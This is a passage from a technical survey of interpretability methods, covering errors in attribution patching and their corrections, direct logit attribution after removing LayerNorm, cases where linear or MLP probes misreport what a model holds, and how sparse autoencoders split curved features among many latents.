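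Kramár and colleagues, who tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, concentrated on important components that attribution patching ranks too low. In their procedure, these underestimates do more harm than overestimates, because a researcher patches only the top-ranked components exactly and so never checks the ones ranked too low. They traced many of the missed components to saturated softmax. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after a change to a query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the two-key example, it would start from the true change of −0.88 instead of the estimate of −0.02. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

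Kramár and colleagues also found that some components have a direct effect on the output and an opposite effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +0.1, ten times too small. AtP* sets the gradient through one layer at a time to zero, which disturbs the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They warn that AtP* can still miss components, so they patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compute an upper bound on the largest effect it may have missed.

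The choice of score also affects how accurate a linear estimate is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against measuring effects in probabilities, because most patching effects are roughly additive in logits (the raw scores before the final softmax), and converting to probabilities distorts them. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching fails completely when the score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Before any patching, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching estimates an effect of zero for every component.

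### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error directly. They write it as

exact effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the patched activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how quickly H itself changes along the way. For small patches, the Hessian term therefore makes up most of the error. Computing it doesn't require the full matrix H, which would be far too large. One backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating the gradient's product with δ gives Hδ. The total cost is about three times that of ordinary attribution patching.

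Zhang and Wang add the Hessian term to the estimate. In the GELU example, the second derivative at −1 is 0.242, so the correction is ½ × 0.242 × 3² = 1.09, and the estimate rises from −0.25 to 0.84. It now has the right sign but is only 40% of the true value, 2.11. To handle large patches, they also divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the Hessian term at each one. With two steps of 1.5, the GELU estimate becomes 2.14.

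The same quantities give a reliability score, which can warn of a bad estimate without any exact patching:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated effect|

Despite its name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. A score near 1 means the neglected term is about as large as the estimate itself. The score is 4.4 for the GELU example and 4.0 for the two-key softmax at a gap of 6, so it flags both. One correction may not fix a flagged estimate, however. The corrected softmax estimate is −0.10, still far from −0.88.

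They tested the method on attention heads, neurons and residual streams in models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The largest had 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing facts, and "greater than", which asks for a plausible end date after a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". In their main sweep, the median errors relative to exact patching were:

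| Patched component | Attribution patching | With Hessian correction | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Neuron, before GELU | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Neuron, after GELU | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Whole MLP output | 45.6% | 15.7% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
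| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M |

The linear estimate is good for a typical attention head and better still for SAE latents. In GPT-2 Small, the estimated effects of about 2,500 latents at each of two layers had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. Patching an entire residual stream is a much larger change, and the typical error is over 40%. Kramár and colleagues had expected gradients to work better for small components than for whole layers.

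The median error can be small even when errors on the most important components are large. Zhang and Wang therefore also measured attribution patching's average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects. It was 7–69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One GPT-2 Small head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765 and an estimate of 0.174. It ranked 7th of 144 heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so keeping only the top 20 would have left it out of the circuit. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

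A single correction can also increase the error. For indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the top five heads from 22% to 47%, because the patches were too large for a second-order expansion. Splitting each patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error from 20% to 4% on the same task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual completion.

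Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the slope over many points between the old and the new activation. As the number of points grows, the average slope times the distance approaches the exact effect, however curved the response is. But in Pythia-410M the error was still about 18% with 35 points. Unless the response is extremely jagged, this suggests that some of the measured error doesn't come from the missing higher-order terms.

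Circuit researchers often use EAP-IG, a version of the idea that needs less compute. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it averages gradients while the whole input moves from one prompt to the other, to address cases where the response is flat at the starting point. Zhang and Wang note that all the components change together along the way, so a component's score includes its interactions with the others and no longer estimates the effect of patching it alone.

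The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning signal. On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, its AUROC for detecting estimates with errors above 50% was 0.70. At the threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of these bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. This implies that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were also bad. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, and a high score is mostly a reason to run an exact patch. Much of the imprecision came from tiny effects. Without the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects, the AUROC was above 0.97 in every model tested.

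Zhang and Wang suggest using the score to decide which components to correct. But the score's numerator is the size of the single-step correction, so anyone who has computed a component's score can apply that correction without further computation. Selecting components saves computation mainly when the correction takes several steps or the alternative is exact patching.

### Local and downstream curvature

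Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component, not in its own activation function. They compared two measures of curvature for MLP neurons: the second derivative of the final score M with respect to the neuron's input z, and f″(z), the second derivative of the activation function f. In three model families, the first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors of over 750%, far larger than the errors without the correction.

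The result shows that a linear estimate can't be corrected just from how sharply the activation function bends at the current input. The same bend may matter a great deal if later layers amplify the neuron's output and hardly at all if they don't use it, so the correction needs information from the whole network.

It doesn't follow that the activation function causes little of the error. Let M′ and M″ be the first and second derivatives of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The chain rule gives the network's curvature as

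d²M/dz² = M′·f″(z) + M″·f′(z)²

The activation function contributes M′·f″(z), not f″(z) alone. Because M′ differs in size and sign between neurons, the correlation could be close to zero even if the activation function caused all the curvature.

The table of median errors gives a fairer test. Patching a neuron before or after GELU has the same true effect, because the later layers receive the same output. The linear estimates differ because the one made after GELU is affected only by curvature in the later layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before GELU and 6.2% after it, so most of the error for these neurons came from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues chose to measure neurons after the activation function for this reason, which requires no extra computation.

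The claim about downstream curvature is better supported for attention heads and residual streams. Zhang and Wang patched the output of each head after its softmax, and a patch to the residual stream likewise has no activation function of its own, so all the error must arise later. This limits how much a fix aimed at one kind of component can reduce the error. On the heads of Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 4.4%, which fell to 2.9% with Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP* and to 1.0% with the Hessian correction. The test understates the benefit of AtP*, whose softmax repair applies to queries and keys and not to the outputs of heads.

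Edin and colleagues also modify the gradient, but they do so to estimate what would happen if several components changed at once. Their method, GIM, smooths the softmax, holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradient of products. They report the best results to date on one track of a benchmark for finding circuits. On 12 of 13 tasks, Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of the most important heads one at a time. These results don't conflict, because changing components together can have a different effect from changing them one at a time. In the example with two redundant tokens, removing either one has no effect but removing both has a large effect, so a single score per token can't capture both cases.

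### Direct logit attribution and the removal of LayerNorm

Direct logit attribution uses a simpler linear estimate. It estimates how much a component contributes to an output token's score without passing through any later attention or MLP block. The only non-linear step on this path is the final normalisation. The method holds the normalisation's divisor fixed and multiplies the component's output by the output matrix.

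In the two-component example, suppose the token's score is the sum of the two normalised coordinates, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. With the divisor fixed at 5, direct logit attribution assigns 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B. But removing either component and renormalising lowers the score to 1, so the true direct effect of each is 0.4. The attributions still add up to 1.4, so checking their sum against the score would not reveal the error.

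Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap between the attribution and the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. This gap is an error if a researcher reads the attribution as the result of removing the head. But Edin and colleagues fix the divisor deliberately, because they want a component's contribution before normalisation rescales the others to compensate.

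They then removed LayerNorm from the model, extending the method in Heimersheim's (2024) *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. They replaced the divisor σ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals, although they are overconfident. In GPT-2 Small, the error of direct logit attribution fell to 0%, compared with 58% in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. Once the divisor is constant, the attribution and the direct effect have the same formula, so the error has to be zero, and the experiment's main contribution is measuring how large the error is in the ordinary model.

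Many researchers also expected attribution patching to improve when LayerNorm was removed. Heimersheim quotes Nanda's remark that "LayerNorm completely breaks things", and they expected the most damage in the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues compared exact and estimated patches to the residual stream on 480 prompts for indirect object identification. Removing LayerNorm made no clear difference. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

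The two results are compatible because the estimates cover different parts of the network. Direct logit attribution skips all the later blocks, so LayerNorm is its only source of error, and removing LayerNorm removes that error. A patch to the residual stream affects every later attention and MLP block. Even without LayerNorm, those blocks contain softmax, GELU and the product of queries and keys, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that such non-linearities probably limit attribution patching. This agrees with Zhang and Wang's finding that errors in estimates for the residual stream arise downstream.

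The experiment shows that removing LayerNorm, the most notorious non-linearity, isn't enough to make a transformer respond linearly. LayerNorm may still have contributed to the errors in the original model, because the network changed as it adapted to the removal, and its other non-linear parts may have taken over some of LayerNorm's role. The comparison also covers only one task in the smallest GPT-2 model.

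The final softmax doesn't appear to be the main source of the error either. Zhang and Wang patched a sample of last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M before GELU. They found an error of 41% when they measured effects in log-probabilities and 33% when they used raw logits, which avoid that softmax. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and most of the error remains with raw logits.

### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

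Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors are not random. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each tended to be wrong in the same direction from one prompt to the next. Averaging does not remove such consistent errors, so a result from thousands of prompts can look very precise and still be wrong.

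The regularity also makes the errors easier to correct. On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this method reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time entirely on exact patches for the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than the Hessian corrections at the settings they tested, and it still helped in a model with 32 billion parameters.

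The sample has to represent ordinary components. Adjusting by the median error of the components with the largest estimates increased the overall error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts also had mixed results, reducing the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual completion in two Qwen models but increasing it by 52% on indirect object identification in one of them. The increase was probably because the exact measurements came disproportionately from components with large estimates.

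## When does a linear probe give the wrong answer about what a model holds?

A linear probe can miss a concept that the network holds, or score well with a direction that mixes the concept with something else. In both cases, training runs normally and the score looks ordinary. Researchers can check attribution patching against exact patching, but they rarely have a comparable check for a linear probe, because nobody knows in advance what a language model stores.

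### A feature stored in the size of a projection

*Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, released in 2026 by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, contains an example of a concept that a linear probe misses. Entrants receive a small network that detects eight features of a short text: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A fixed encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and an MLP turns those into eight yes-or-no predictions, each more than 95% accurate. In one hidden layer of 64 neurons, all but one of the features lie along directions.

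Linear probes on that layer score an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features but 0.487 for country, which is no better than guessing. A small MLP probe scores 0.987 for country. A researcher with only the linear probes would have good reason to trust them, since they worked on every other feature, and would wrongly conclude that the layer had discarded country. The network's accurate output exposes the mistake, as it did with the division network, but a researcher studying a concept that the network never outputs would not have this check.

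When the other features are combined in pairs with AND, OR and exclusive-or (true when exactly one of the two is true), the best of the 63 combinations agrees with the country label on only 51.2% of texts. Country is therefore a separate feature, and its unusual form must come from the geometry of the activations, not from a badly chosen variable, which was the cause for the black and white Othello stones.

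A quadratic probe can reveal that geometry. It adds squares and products of coordinates to the linear score:

score = xᵀAx + w·x + b

Here x is the activation and A is a symmetric matrix of weights. Reducing the 64 dimensions to the eight with the most variance limits the number of weights, and the quadratic probe then scores 0.973. This reduction would have failed if country had been encoded in a low-variance direction.

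The matrix A also shows which directions matter. Any symmetric matrix allows the rewriting

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

where the eigenvectors qᵢ are perpendicular directions and the eigenvalues λᵢ are their weights. Each term depends on how far x extends along qᵢ and not on which way. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary between yes and no is a closed surface like an egg. If one is much larger than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, with one answer between them and the other outside.

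For country, the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude is −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. Because it is negative, moving away from zero along q₁ in either direction lowers the score, so country texts lie near zero on this axis. An eigenvalue's size depends on the scaling of the coordinates, so testing the axis by itself is a useful check. The squared projection onto q₁ alone scores 0.944.

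This axis is nearly the same as the food probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. Its similarity with every other feature's direction is below 0.4. The squared projection onto the food direction predicts country almost as well as the MLP does.

| What predicts country | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation (shorter means country) | 0.79 |
| Squared projection onto q₁ | 0.944 |
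| Quadratic probe on eight dimensions | 0.973 |
| Squared projection onto the food direction | 0.976 |
| MLP probe | 0.987 |

In a simplified version, texts with neither food nor country sit at −3 on this axis, those with only country at −1, those with both at +1, and those with only food at +3. A positive value indicates food, and an absolute value below 2 indicates country. The average position is zero both with and without a country, so a difference of means can't detect country on this axis, and logistic regression gives the axis a weight of zero. All four combinations are about equally common in the data, so the network isn't relying on a correlation between food and country.

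An MLP probe predicts country with 94.7% accuracy from one well-chosen dimension and 97.3% from two. In the plane of those two dimensions, country texts lie near the centre, and the angle around the centre indicates food and sentiment. The network relies on this arrangement. Moving country texts outwards, with everything outside the plane held fixed, flips the network's country prediction 99.2% of the time. Moving the other texts inwards flips it 82.1% of the time. Either edit changes only about 1% of the predictions for other features.

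The result also depends on where the probe is placed. Just before the layer's ReLU, a linear probe predicts country well, mostly from 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every text. The ReLU sets those values to zero, which removes the linear copy and leaves only the distance from the centre. The next layer turns that distance back into a linear signal. A researcher who probed one step earlier or one layer later would have reported that the model represents country linearly.

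BlueDot chose this network because it breaks the usual pattern, so it provides no evidence about how often language models store features this way. It does show that a linear probe can score at chance on a feature the network still uses, while the same procedure works almost perfectly on neighbouring features.

### Directions fitted on narrow data

A linear probe can also succeed too easily. If a network stores only features a and b, each along its own direction, no linear probe can read their exclusive-or, as in the Othello example. That requires a third direction. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that language models often have one, even for pairs of features with no obvious use. Marks (2024) tried to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but the experiments supported Shah's claim.

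Marks used true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B predicted whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, though a model has no apparent reason to compute this. Their accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect, as it was for every other pair of features that Marks tried. Marks then centred the negated and plain statements separately, so that linear probes could no longer tell the two groups apart, but probes could still predict whether exactly one of the two words appeared.

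This matters even to someone with no interest in exclusive-ors. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for a, and b happens to be false throughout the training data. On that data, a and the exclusive-or of a and b are identical. Write each feature as +1 for true and −1 for false, and let c be the exclusive-or, so that c = −ab. If the directions for a and c are perpendicular and equally prominent, training gives them equal weight:

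- On the training data b = −1, so c = a and the score is a + c = 2a, which is always right.
- On new data where b = +1, c = −a and the score is a + c = 0, which carries no information.

A probe for truth trained only on statements about geography might partly read "true, exclusive-or not about geography", which matches truth on every statement about geography. A held-out test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because it too contains only statements about geography. Marks distinguishes this from spurious correlation, because topic does not correlate with truth in the training data. Shah replied that it is the same problem, since truth and the exclusive-or feature do correlate there. Either way, the researcher would have to vary the topic to notice it.

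Probes can still work when a stored feature differs between training and use, although the argument, taken at full strength, predicts that they should always fail. Marks's own truth probe, trained on statements beginning with "Alice:", worked well on statements beginning with "Bob:". It transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. The most likely explanation is that exclusive-ors are represented more weakly than ordinary features. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" appeared among the three directions of highest variance, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. If c extends a third as far as a, the score is (1 + 1/9)a = 1.11a in training and (1 − 1/9)a = 0.89a on the new data. The sign is still right, but the margin is a fifth smaller, so noise will cause more errors.

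It is less clear why the exclusive-or is readable at all. One commenter on the post suggested that a network writes a slightly differently depending on b, for instance because features compete for attention in the same softmax. If the network stores a along v + εb·d instead of v, where ε is small and d is another direction, the activation contains

a(v + εb·d) = a·v + ε·ab·d

and the product ab is the exclusive-or with its sign reversed. A small interaction of this kind would produce a faint but readable exclusive-or without any circuit devoted to it. Marks put more weight on a related idea, that probes add up weak signals from many features that correlate with "a and b", but was not satisfied with any explanation. Another commenter, using a different model, reached only 75% on an exclusive-or, which a probe can achieve by computing OR instead.

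*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives another reason for probes to favour the plain feature. In its toy network, which computes the AND of pairs of inputs, a linear readout can recover either a single input or an exclusive-or, but the largest weight needed is 4 for the input and 13.3 for the exclusive-or. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, which pushes the probes towards the input. This reduces the mixing but does not prevent it.

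### Readable concepts in untrained networks

A linear probe can read many properties from a wide layer, including an exclusive-or. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the known result that a sufficiently wide random network makes almost any smooth property of its input linearly readable. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 neurons.

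They therefore also predicted the activations from the variables and measured how much of the activations' variance the variables explained. At a width of 1,024 neurons, the variables explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights to report the variables. In a network trained without that penalty, the variables explained 78%, although its forward probe was just as accurate.

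The next test used DINOv3, an image model from Meta, on artificial scenes with four people and two animals. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the objects' positions. The same architecture with random weights reached 66% with a tuned probe penalty. The gap was proportionally much wider in reverse, where the positions linearly explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's activations and 2% in the random model's. Training had clearly added structure, but most of the variation in the trained model's activations had no linear relation to the positions.

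Kutluozen and colleagues also drew each scene in two visual styles, so they could train a probe on one style and test it on the other. Within one style, a probe on DINOv3's averaged image features explained 82% of the variance in position. In the other style, it explained only 16% or 31%, depending on which style it was trained on, even after they rescaled its output to fit the new images. As with the exclusive-or, testing within one style would not have revealed this drop.

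A low reverse score does not mean the model lacks the concept. A general-purpose model stores many things, so any single set of variables may explain little of the variance, and a feature stored along a curve will also score low. Kutluozen and colleagues present the measure as a way to find out how much of a representation a concept occupies, which probe accuracy does not show.

### What a stronger probe can compute

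In the BlueDot network, an MLP probe found what the linear probe had missed, but MLP probes can also mislead because they can compute a concept that the network never did. An MLP can learn the exclusive-or of a and b from activations that contain only a and b, or learn to add from the embeddings of the two numbers in "3 + 4". In these cases, a researcher can correctly conclude from the probe's high score that the concept can be computed from the activations, but would be wrong to conclude that the network computed it.

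Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, address part of this problem. The researcher assigns the labels to inputs at random, then trains a second, identical probe on the same activations. Selectivity is the difference between the two probes' accuracies. If both probes score well, the first probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity or from the choice of labels.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used control tasks with MLP probes that predict the answers to simple word tasks from a language model's activations. An answer counted as correct if it was among the probe's ten highest-ranked tokens. The probes named the colour of new objects correctly 82–88% of the time in all six models, but the control probes scored 88–99%. With only about eight colours, a probe could include all the common ones among its ten guesses every time and ignore the activation. Many probes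 also memorised their training examples. Of the 591 that answered at least 95% of those examples correctly, 426 scored below 10% on new inputs.

But selectivity can be high even when the probe, rather than the model, computes the concept. If the activations contain a and b, an MLP probe can learn their exclusive-or and apply it to new inputs, but it can't do the same with random labels because they follow no rule. The real probe then scores highly and the control probe doesn't, so selectivity is high even if the model never computed the exclusive-or.

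Another approach is to limit what the probe can compute. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the limit from two requirements. The first is that the choice of coordinates should not matter. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models give identical output scores, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. So for every probe that works on one model, the family of probes should contain a counterpart that works on the other. The second requirement is that the family be small, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list.

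Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. For a single coordinate x, a family that contains x² must also contain (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, because shifting the coordinate must not matter. It must therefore contain x and 1, but it needs nothing else. A family that contains ReLU(x) must contain ReLU(x − t) for every shift t, and no finite list of functions can produce all of those. Linear probes have degree one, and the quadratic probe that found country has degree two.

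A full quadratic probe needs about 8.4 million weights for an activation with 4,096 dimensions. Lee and Kondor therefore mostly use a product of two linear readings plus a linear term:

score = α(u·x + r)(v·x + s) + w·x + b

The country feature fits this form with u = v, since its score is essentially a squared projection. An exclusive-or also has this form, because it is a product of two features. On an artificial exclusive-or in 64 dimensions, a linear probe was 50.1% accurate and a full quadratic probe was 100% accurate.

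Another test used three Pythia models to examine whether a subject and verb agree in number. The inputs were the scores of 30 linear probes on each of the two words. A linear combination of those scores had an AUROC of 0.73–0.76, compared with 0.90–0.96 for the product form. The full quadratic form scored in between because it overfitted. A similar combination can be useful for safety monitoring. Detecting when a model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one requires the exclusive-or of "risky request" and "refusal". The product form raised the AUROC on that task from 0.906 to 0.976.

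These are good results for a monitor, which only has to be accurate, but they are weak evidence about the network. Agreement depends on the product of two number features, one from each word, and here the probe multiplied them. A quadratic probe can compute the exclusive-or of any two linearly stored features, so restricting the degree reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The restriction is still informative, because if a linear probe fails and a quadratic one succeeds, the concept is at most one multiplication away from something linear. An MLP's success sets no such limit. The symmetry argument covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor accept that earlier layers may call for other families of probes.

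### Unreadable through the output matrix

Nadaf's main experiment compared reading with steering, using function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks. Nadaf computed each one as the difference of means between prompts with worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and prompts without examples. The study covered 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

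To read answers from the activations, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Nadaf counted steering or reading as successful if it was right more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of model and task. In ten, the vector steered the model but the lens could not read the answer at any layer, and in only three was it the other way round. MLP probes then recovered five of the ten. The table shows two of those five, followed by three of the cases that remained:

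| Model and task | Steering | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Gemma instruct, first letter of a word | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Llama base, first letter of a word | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Gemma instruct, object colours | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

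Nadaf never tried an ordinary linear probe, so the experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the five recovered answers were stored non-linearly. The logit lens is close to a linear probe with weights fixed in advance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the output matrix uses only the first, and the layer stores the answer in the second. The lens will find nothing, but a trained linear probe will recover the answer perfectly. Nadaf also tried a version of the lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, which recovered one of the ten cases. That version would fail in this example too, because it can't move information between coordinates.

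Unlike the lens, the MLP probes were non-linear and were trained on labelled answers, and either advantage could explain the five recoveries. The recoveries therefore show only that the lens could not read these answers through the output matrix, and it is still unknown whether a linear probe could read them.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between steering and reading. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, usually up to five tokens, but the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. For capitals in the Llama base model, the lens found that token at most 7.8% of the time, even in steered activations. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the steered model probably often produced the capital a token or two later, or began it with a different token from the one Nadaf looked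 for.

The five cases that no decoder could read are also weaker evidence of missing information than they appear. Three of them are object colours, where guessing the common colours already gives a top-ten score near the maximum, so even a perfect probe could hardly have beaten its control. The lens read colours in some of the other models, with a score of 0.729 in the Gemma base model, but the MLP test found nothing in any of the six. The MLP probes also scored zero for capitals in the Gemma base model, where the lens scored 0.933. They were tested on countries absent from their training data, and most of those countries' capitals had probably never appeared among their training answers.

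## What do sparse autoencoders report when a feature is not a single direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions from unlabelled activations, so researchers don't have to choose a concept first, as they do when training a probe. The SAE produces this list whether or not the network stores its features along directions. If a feature lies on a curve, as days and numbers appear to in some language models, the SAE may divide the curve among several latents and can still explain nearly 100% of the variance.

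### What the training loss rewards

When a yes-or-no feature lies along one direction, a single latent keeps both the reconstruction error and the penalty on the sum of the latents low. Adding a second latent for the same feature brings no benefit.

With a circle, extra latents do help, because they can lower the loss even when reconstruction is already perfect. Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly. (Opposite directions need separate latents because latents can't be negative.) A point at 45° is then 0.71 right plus 0.71 up, so the latents sum to 1.41. A single latent pointing at 45° could reconstruct the same point with a value of 1, which incurs a smaller penalty. Averaged over the circle, the sum is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, and it can fall to 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24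 while reconstruction stays exact.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but their limit on the number of active latents creates a similar incentive. If the circle uses one active latent instead of two, the other can represent a different feature.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the latents divided the circle among themselves, which they call tiling. Each latent fired on its own arc, and the arcs became narrower as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until dozens of them covered the circle.

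### Variance explained on a circle

The effect on the usual score is easy to calculate. Take N evenly spaced directions and let only the nearest latent be active, as in a TopK SAE with k = 1. For a point at an angle t from the nearest direction, the latent's value is cos t and the squared error is sin² t. The total variance is 1, so the variance explained is the average of cos² t over an arc from −π/N to π/N:

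variance explained = 1/2 + N·sin(2π/N)/(4π)

| Latents on the circle | Arc per latent | Variance explained | Cosine similarity of neighbouring directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 82% | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 95% | 0.71 |
| 24 | 15° | 99.4% | 0.97 |

The score is nearly perfect, but it does not show that the feature is a circle. A researcher who inspects the 24 latents one at a time will find 24 narrow detectors, each with a plausible label.

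The days of the week are a cleaner case because they occupy only seven points. In the idealised version, seven latents reconstruct those points exactly, and each fires on one day. The labels "Monday" to "Sunday" would all be accurate, but they would not show that the network arranges the days in a cycle. When many latents are spaced around a cycle, neighbouring decoder directions are almost the same, which hints at the structure. With only four latents, neighbouring directions are perpendicular, as those of two unrelated features might be.

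### Rare features that the SAE never learns

Tiling also uses up latents. Suppose a curved feature is active on one token in ten, and one more latent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average gain is 0.0001 per token. A latent for a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 might lower the loss on that token by 1, for an average gain of 0.00001. Training will favour dividing the common feature more finely over learning the rare one.

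Michaud and colleagues turned this trade-off into a model of how SAEs scale. They rank features by frequency and assume that the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α). If all features are of the yes-or-no kind, an SAE with N latents learns the N most common ones. If features are curved, they assume that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the number of features discovered grows only as

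N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For instance, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation with 100 million latents, one common feature was curved and all the others were yes-or-no. When β was small, the best allocation assigned about 97 million latents to the curved feature, and the SAE discovered only about 3 million features in total. The loss still fell smoothly as the simulated SAE grew, so a researcher watching it would see ordinary progress.

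It is not yet known whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which would be low enough to cause the problem. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, and the SAEs learned a compact set of axes instead of tiling. They consider varying distances more realistic and see this result as the best argument that the problem may not arise in practice.

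The difference is likely because a ReLU latent fires when a dot product exceeds a threshold, and the dot product depends on length as well as angle. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires within 26° of its direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5, so it can't isolate a fixed arc. This reasoning doesn't extend to TopK, which compares latents with each other. The experiments covered ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both use thresholds.

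The evidence from real models is indirect. Michaud and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that the firing frequencies of latents fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, and took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives an exponent of −(1+α), so α would be negative over that range, which would point to the harmless case. In any case, latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies.

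They also looked for latents with nearly identical directions, which heavy tiling should produce, and found few in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one SAE they checked, the neighbour never fired. The share was larger in an image model, but those latents may just be duplicates.

### Concept manifolds in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested SAEs on concepts whose geometry they had already measured. A manifold here means a smooth line or surface, often curved, on which nearby points have similar meanings. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

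- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active at every point. The four-latent circle comes close to this.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region and few regions overlap, as in the circle with one active latent.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions are active, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

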